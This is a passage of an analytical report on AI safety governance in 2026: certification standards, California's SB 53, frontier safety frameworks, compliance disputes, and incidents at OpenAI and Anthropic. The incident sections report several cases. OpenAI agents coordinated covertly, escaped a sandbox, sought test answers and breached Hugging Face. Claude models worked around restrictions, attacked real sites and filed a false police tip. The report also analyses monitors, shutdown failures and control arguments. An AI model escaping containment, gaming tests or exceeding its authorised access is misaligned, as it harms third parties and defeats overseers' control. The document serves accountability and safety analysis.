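To get a certificate, a company has to name who is responsible for approving changes to a model, which a fast-growing company may never have decided. It also has to keep records, which later let an investigator compare its plans with its actions. Outside auditors can also ask awkward questions that employees have stopped asking. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing risks specific to AI when detailed laws could not keep up with the technology.

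Companies also have commercial reasons to get certified. Sigman lists customers' trust and competitive advantage among the benefits, and mentions that Microsoft requires certificates from some of its suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Meyer and Rowan would expect some of those suppliers to adopt the system to satisfy Microsoft and keep working much as before.

The published results do little to distinguish the two kinds of company. AWS had no findings in its surveillance audit of November 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot passed its 2026 audit with no non-conformities and no suggested improvements, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. Microsoft called this a recertification, although the rules require only a surveillance audit a year after the first certificate, and that audit need not cover the whole system. A well-run company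 could get such a result honestly, but the Coast Guard also recorded no discrepancies on the Deepwater Horizon in the summer of 2009, and that September BP's auditors counted 390 overdue maintenance routines. A developer's published account of a serious fault that its auditors had found, and of what it changed as a result, would be more persuasive.

Records may also become weaker evidence as AI makes them easier to produce. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that AI agents help Microsoft's engineers with assessments and reviews, while people make the final decisions. This may well improve the assessments, but an auditor can no longer assume from a complete file that somebody at least spent time on the risk.

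The companies and Sigman describe processes and benefits but give no incident figures showing that certified developers have fewer accidents. A fair comparison would be difficult because most of the obvious candidates already hold certificates, the certificates differ in scope, and a developer with a good system will probably detect and report more incidents than one with a bad system. It would be more informative to compare activities inside and outside the certificate's scope at one company, or the same product before and after certification, using the same definition of an incident throughout.

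### The European quality-management standard

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard for how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls under the EU's AI Act. According to CEPA, once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring that presumption, because the ISO standard covers AI management in general rather than particular legal duties. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, which small firms may struggle to afford.

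The presumption gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, but an official who thinks a company's controls are inadequate will have to explain why following it was not enough. BSEE is in a similar position in the Gulf of Mexico, where it has to justify any precaution beyond its own regulations. Nobody will know for some time how European officials will handle this, because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. Those duties depend largely on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The new standard is therefore unlikely to bring the training of a frontier model under audit.

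## Frontier safety frameworks and the disputes over whether developers followed them

Developers have written their own rules for the training and internal use of frontier models. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, link tests for dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They were voluntary until January 2026, when a California law, SB 53, began to require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

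Watchdog groups have accused developers of breaking their own safety frameworks in three cases, one involving xAI before the law took effect and two involving OpenAI since. The companies deny the accusations, mostly by disputing what their rules required. As of early December 2026, no court or official was publicly known to have decided any of the three.

### How a framework works

METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

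OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

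Staff test each model against the thresholds. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI used three sets of cybersecurity tests. In one, the model had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. It succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and it reached OpenAI's thresholds on all three sets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, explains that the company treated the model as High because it could no longer rule out High capability, although the results did not prove it.

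OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI has to approve it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not commit the company to any particular protective practice. Management's power to reject the group's advice supports their point, although a guarantee is a lot to ask of any policy.

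### What SB 53 requires

The main duties below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The full set of duties applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

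| Subject | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| New models | Publish summaries of the risk assessments made under the framework, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
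| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless it was reasonable and in good faith |

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover models that only its own staff use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Such models do not appear in the published scopes of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so SB 53 goes further in this respect.

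Like a British safety case, the framework binds the company that wrote it, but California, unlike Britain, does not have a regulator judge whether the company's rules are adequate. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer that sets its thresholds high enough will rarely have to act under its framework.

SB 53 does not require audits. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it need not hire any. According to Lawfare, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

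Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher thinks a penalty that size will deter nobody when investors value OpenAI at $730 billion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the accusations in both OpenAI disputes. A lawsuit would probably hurt a company's reputation more than its finances, but someone first has to find enough evidence to bring one.

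The definition of a critical safety incident excludes most near misses, so it has the same weakness as a count of kicks that leaves out the harmless ones. If someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, the developer has to report it only if somebody is hurt or killed. The one important exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which must be reported even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

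The law's new protection for whistleblowers covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. But the new protection might not cover someone in a job like that of the Deepwater Horizon electronics technician who testified about the silenced gas alarms.

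Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on similar duties. For example, they must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI uses a single document as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its European framework.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It included a rule that was unusually easy to check. As Gallagher reports it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

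A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9 per cent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI had disclosed the result in its own documents, though it may have hoped nobody would compare it with the policy.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself than in one that only chats. The rule as Gallagher describes it has no exception for coding models, so xAI's reply is weak. But METR's comparison quotes the framework as listing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and a lawyer could argue that this wording promises very little.

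xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. This may reflect a real improvement in honesty, but a company that adjusted a model until it just passed the test would get the same result.

No official could have decided the case under SB 53, because xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the law existed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework concerns one row of a three-column table in that document, the row for High cybersecurity capability.

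| Column | Contents, in brief |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risk | Attackers could automate and scale up attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, models able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring or sandboxes could stop it from tracking all its other risks |
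| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

Misalignment here means the model works against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

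OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The company already monitored its employees' use of such models, but only after the fact. In the system card, it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. It also said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

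Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026) raised the question of compliance again after an incident with OpenAI's models in July.

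The framework's wording supports the accusers' reading. The column of safeguards does not mention autonomy, and a reader would expect any condition on a requirement to appear beside it. A separate table in the framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy, for models rated High in any area. The cybersecurity rule would add little to that table if it also applied only to autonomous models.

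OpenAI's reading is still possible. The safeguards presumably address the risks in the neighbouring column, where the risk that a model will escape control appears only in combination with autonomy. Even a careful outsider had hedged on this point long before the dispute. In April 2025, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added "probably".

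The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy is also mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by the security firm Irregular. But US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the network tests suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this ability.

In effect, OpenAI used two standards of proof. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The second standard is hard to justify when the company has no good way to look for evidence. OpenAI had also downgraded autonomy in its framework. Until April 2025, the framework had a broader category called model autonomy. The new version split this category up and put long-range autonomy on a list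 for further research, because OpenAI did not consider its account of the danger mature enough.

### Why such a rule is hard to audit

An auditor needs a requirement whose meaning doesn't change after the event. If an auditor had visited OpenAI the week before the release, the plain wording of the safeguards column would have made the monitoring inadequate, and the auditor should have recorded a non-conformity. There would have been nothing to record under the meaning OpenAI gave later. A company that can choose between the two readings after a release can always choose the one under which it complied.

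Knowing OpenAI's interpretation in advance would not have helped the auditor much either. Under that interpretation, the safeguards depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure reliably. The auditor could have confirmed that the Safety Advisory Group had discussed the question, but not that its answer was right. Transocean's crews similarly judged for themselves whether a job was risky enough to need a written procedure.

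Gallagher describes a related problem with Google's framework. Google promised new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but Google decides what counts as material. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A rise of that size looks material to most people. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, then said that it had also done additional ones and that they confirmed the model was safe.

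A court could settle such questions, but only if the Attorney General sued. Ambiguity might then help a company less than it expects, because the statute excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework.

### The missing assessments for Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI set three tiers for loss of control. A tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control.

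OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. But it also wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers were exploratory.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tier in any category, and no section on loss of control, for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies may choose their own rules but "you have to follow through with it".

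OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

This reply works for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but not for loss of control. The new framework's top cybersecurity tier has almost the same definition as the old framework's Critical threshold, so readers can infer Astra's tier from its Critical rating. The new framework doesn't define any tiers for harmful manipulation, so there is none to assign. But the old framework has no category for loss of control, so its ratings cannot replace the missing assessment.

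OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in realistic tests, Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. This comparison is useful, but it does not show whether Astra can evade monitoring, which is what separates the tiers.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and published no summary, it seems to have a legal problem. If it made no assessment, it seems to have departed from the framework, unless it can rely on the words "where appropriate and practicable". The Attorney General could find out which happened by asking for the internal records, but the public cannot, and the accusation remains unproven.

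### Changes close to a release

Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks because the technology changes quickly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document". OpenAI issued the updated version in April 2025, the same month as the safety report for its o3 model. The company explained that stronger models would need more planning and that more frequent releases called for tests it could run at scale.

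The clarification about autonomy appeared in the safety report for the model it affected, so outsiders could not comment on it beforehand. OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, a few weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the revision to the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that only wanted better paperwork would not need to take on that overhead, so this revision was at least partly a real change.

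Anthropic changed its framework more openly and drastically. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law, leaving the more detailed policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. Gallagher does not connect the change to a particular model, but cites reasons given by Anthropic's staff, including chief scientist Jared Kaplan, who said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

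Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. DNV was under similar pressure when it endorsed Transocean's certificate in April 2010. Such pressure is a reason to add milder responses, such as a delay or a limit on internal use, but it does not by itself justify removing the drastic one.

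SB 53 requires a developer that changes its safety framework to publish and justify the change within 30 days. It does not require a risk assessment beforehand, as offshore management of change does. The wording appears to let a company relax a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change up to a month after making it.

### What outside verification would need

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, studies how to put SB 53 into practice. Its title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law. The state trusts companies to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

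Carnegie's researchers think California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models and assess safeguards. They also want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, and they think officials still have to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Carnegie discloses that several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports. The researchers describe SB 53 as a first step. That seems generous when it comes to checking safeguards, because the statute does not give any official the right to enter a company and test whether they work.

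OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announces a voluntary pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, a way to resolve disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This is closer to the audits Cullen wanted after Piper Alpha than a document review would be, but OpenAI chose the assessors and no law obliges it to continue.

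Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits but are still learning about the pitfalls. In December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a California bill called the Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to cover model development.

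Gallagher doubts that audits would be enough. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the thin document it wrote for SB 53 would probably find that it had, because the document requires so little. Gallagher prefers the financial accounting model, in which an expert body overseen by a regulator writes the standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who advised on Carnegie's report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards.

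Ball's objection has some force against fixed thresholds, but less against requiring companies to decide in advance what their own rules mean. California could require each developer to state, before a release, which safeguards the model's ratings trigger and how it tested every condition attached to them. OpenAI would then have had to explain how it interpreted the autonomy rule, and admit it had no robust test for autonomy, while it could still delay GPT-5.3-Codex.

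## What incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed about their controls

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

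After an offshore accident, investigators ask which control the company had written down, whether it was operating, who noticed the failure, whom they told and what the company stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to answer most of these questions about their own incidents. The Chemical Safety Board needed a court order to get some of Transocean's records, whereas OpenAI published a technical report roughly five weeks after discovering its part in the attack. But most of these answers come from the companies themselves, and California's Attorney General has accused OpenAI of withholding information about other incidents.

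### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers. It had left out the safeguards it builds into its products because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for each other on a shared internal service. They used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet and looked for answers to the test. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

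Developers have good reason to test a model without its usual safeguards, just as a drilling crew has good reason to replace heavy mud with seawater in a negative test. But the crew then depends on the remaining barriers and on somebody watching the gauge. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because staff improved their monitoring using what they learned from this attack.

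Even without the monitors, OpenAI's staff had several warnings, most of which appear in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or outsiders noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared notes, and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the shared notes | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
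| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, unaware of its own role |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

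The alert of 27 June is the most damaging. Two weeks before the attack, on-call staff had traced the activity to the right test and found the shared notes, yet the test continued. OpenAI writes that the notes and their significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. If so, the staff's finding had not reached those leaders after eight days. OpenAI's shorter account includes a timeline of sixteen events but omits this alert.

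On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's engineers fixed the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI had fixed these flaws without finding out why its models kept trying to get out, much as BP drew only technical lessons from the 8 March kick at Macondo.

The test results partly explain what happened. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the attack. A hazard assessment could have examined what a very persistent model would do with a problem it could not solve. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for help in that situation.

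Shutting everything down took ten days. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models behind the attack, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI did not yet have a tool that could find and halt every test of a given kind across the company. In August it promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart.

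### Whether the models had already reached Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. However, another model in Astra's family helped break into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, High but not Critical.

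The dispute is over whether the July models had already reached the higher threshold. Much of the evidence that they had comes from OpenAI's technical report. It describes agents that, with no person directing them, found unknown flaws, wrote programs to exploit them and successfully attacked "hardened production environments". This description is close to the framework's wording.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. One company's servers are not "many critical systems", and the agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. Hundreds of agents pooled their work, so a single model might have achieved much less. But if so, a rating that considers each model alone would underestimate what OpenAI was running. OpenAI also treated Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule that rating out, and after July it would have been hard to rule it out for the research model.

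A higher rating after the attack would have changed little, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. An earlier one would have mattered, but OpenAI was running these tests partly to find out how capable the models were. A developer that is still testing a model's capabilities has to contain it as if it had already reached the threshold.

### The September escape

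OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. For the most severe alerts, it expected its teams to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. If the alert was in the most severe category, responders missed their own deadline by two hours.

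*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first agent escape OpenAI had reported since the August improvements. OpenAI admitted to a gap in its network controls and paused training again. Kahn adds that the company had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. The research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

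In the summer, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the alert that stopped the tests. By September, detection had improved greatly and took minutes. Shutdown is a separate barrier that can fail even when the alarm is fast. On the Deepwater Horizon, weekly tests of the blowout preventer never included its automatic emergency system. An AI developer can find out whether its shutdown works by ordering the shutdown of a running job.

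### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

Anthropic had a similar problem with a contractor. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

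Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases came from tests built by the same partner, and that Anthropic notified everyone affected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The written control was a statement that the connection was off, which nobody had checked. BP and Transocean left a similar gap between them when their bridging document covered fall protection but hardly mentioned blowouts.

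The mistaken connection does not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers the incidents narrow because the models kept to the exercise, never coordinated with other agents, and in some cases tried to stop. By those criteria, they were less serious than OpenAI's.

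*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, covered ordinary websites as well as deliberate hacking tests. Anthropic reported that Claude had acted on real sites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

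In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did not send detectives after an innocent person. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, and filling in a web form takes no dangerous capability, so the thresholds in a frontier safety framework would not have helped. The useful control for this hazard would have been a limit on which sites a model under test could write to, with someone checking the record soon afterwards.

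Anthropic searched its old transcripts thoroughly, but such a search only finds actions that have already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer control that works in real time. When an automatic classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's review found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, without compromising anything outside.

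### Pauses, delays and a halt system

Both companies then stopped work they wanted to do. The table includes later measures from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and pretraining is the large first stage of building a model.

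| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or added | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July to August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A finished product off the market |
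| 9 October | Anthropic | Suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations | Testers can no longer observe models on live websites |
| November | OpenAI | Announced a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order | Frontier training now has no live internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research continues |

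OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold, so if the framework caused the first pause, that would be good evidence that OpenAI follows it. Fortune reported that in August the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only in the first week of August. The attack therefore seems the more likely trigger, at least at first.

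The decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to attribute to OpenAI's own checks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" when OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Outside pressure may have contributed, since the delay came the day before OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting on AI safety.

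Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it, which makes it the clearest case of either company making a sacrifice before something went wrong. But the effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

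### What an AI safety case is

OpenAI's November changes also included safety cases, which Cullen recommended for offshore platforms. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes how an AI developer could write one. The developer would argue, with evidence, that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where it will run.

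Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. A developer can show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that controls such as isolation and monitoring would prevent one. It can also argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning it would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. For much more powerful systems, a developer might defer to AI advisers that have been shown to be credible.

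OpenAI could not have used an inability argument for the July tests, because it was still measuring what the models could do. A control argument would have had to show that the sandbox kept the models off the internet, that monitors were running and that staff would stop the test if a model got out. The claim about the sandbox would have been hard to disprove in advance, because the sandbox's flaws were unknown. But anyone who asked for evidence about the monitors would have learned that they did not cover the test. After 27 June, the claim that staff would stop the test would also have been false.

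The argument also depends on the controls being independent, like the barriers on a well. OpenAI accepts this in its technical report and calls for overlapping controls, so that one compromised service does not give access to the internet.

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype, so it might never have reached either review. A safety case would help with such a model only if OpenAI wrote one for the tests. Otherwise no safety case would cover the tests, just as none covered the well at Montara.

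OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept its safety cases, so it will largely depend on its own staff, and on any outsiders it invites, to challenge them. An independent adviser approved the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft without reading the underlying reports.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

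The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover, not SB 53, so the state is not directly asking a court to settle the earlier disputes over OpenAI's frameworks. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

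California also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew of (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Attorney General Rob Bonta put the number of known incidents at 80.

OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In a fuller defence in its technical report, the company said that it had isolated the tests, that the models got out through previously unknown flaws, and that the attack resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the models' behaviour and publish their own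 report.

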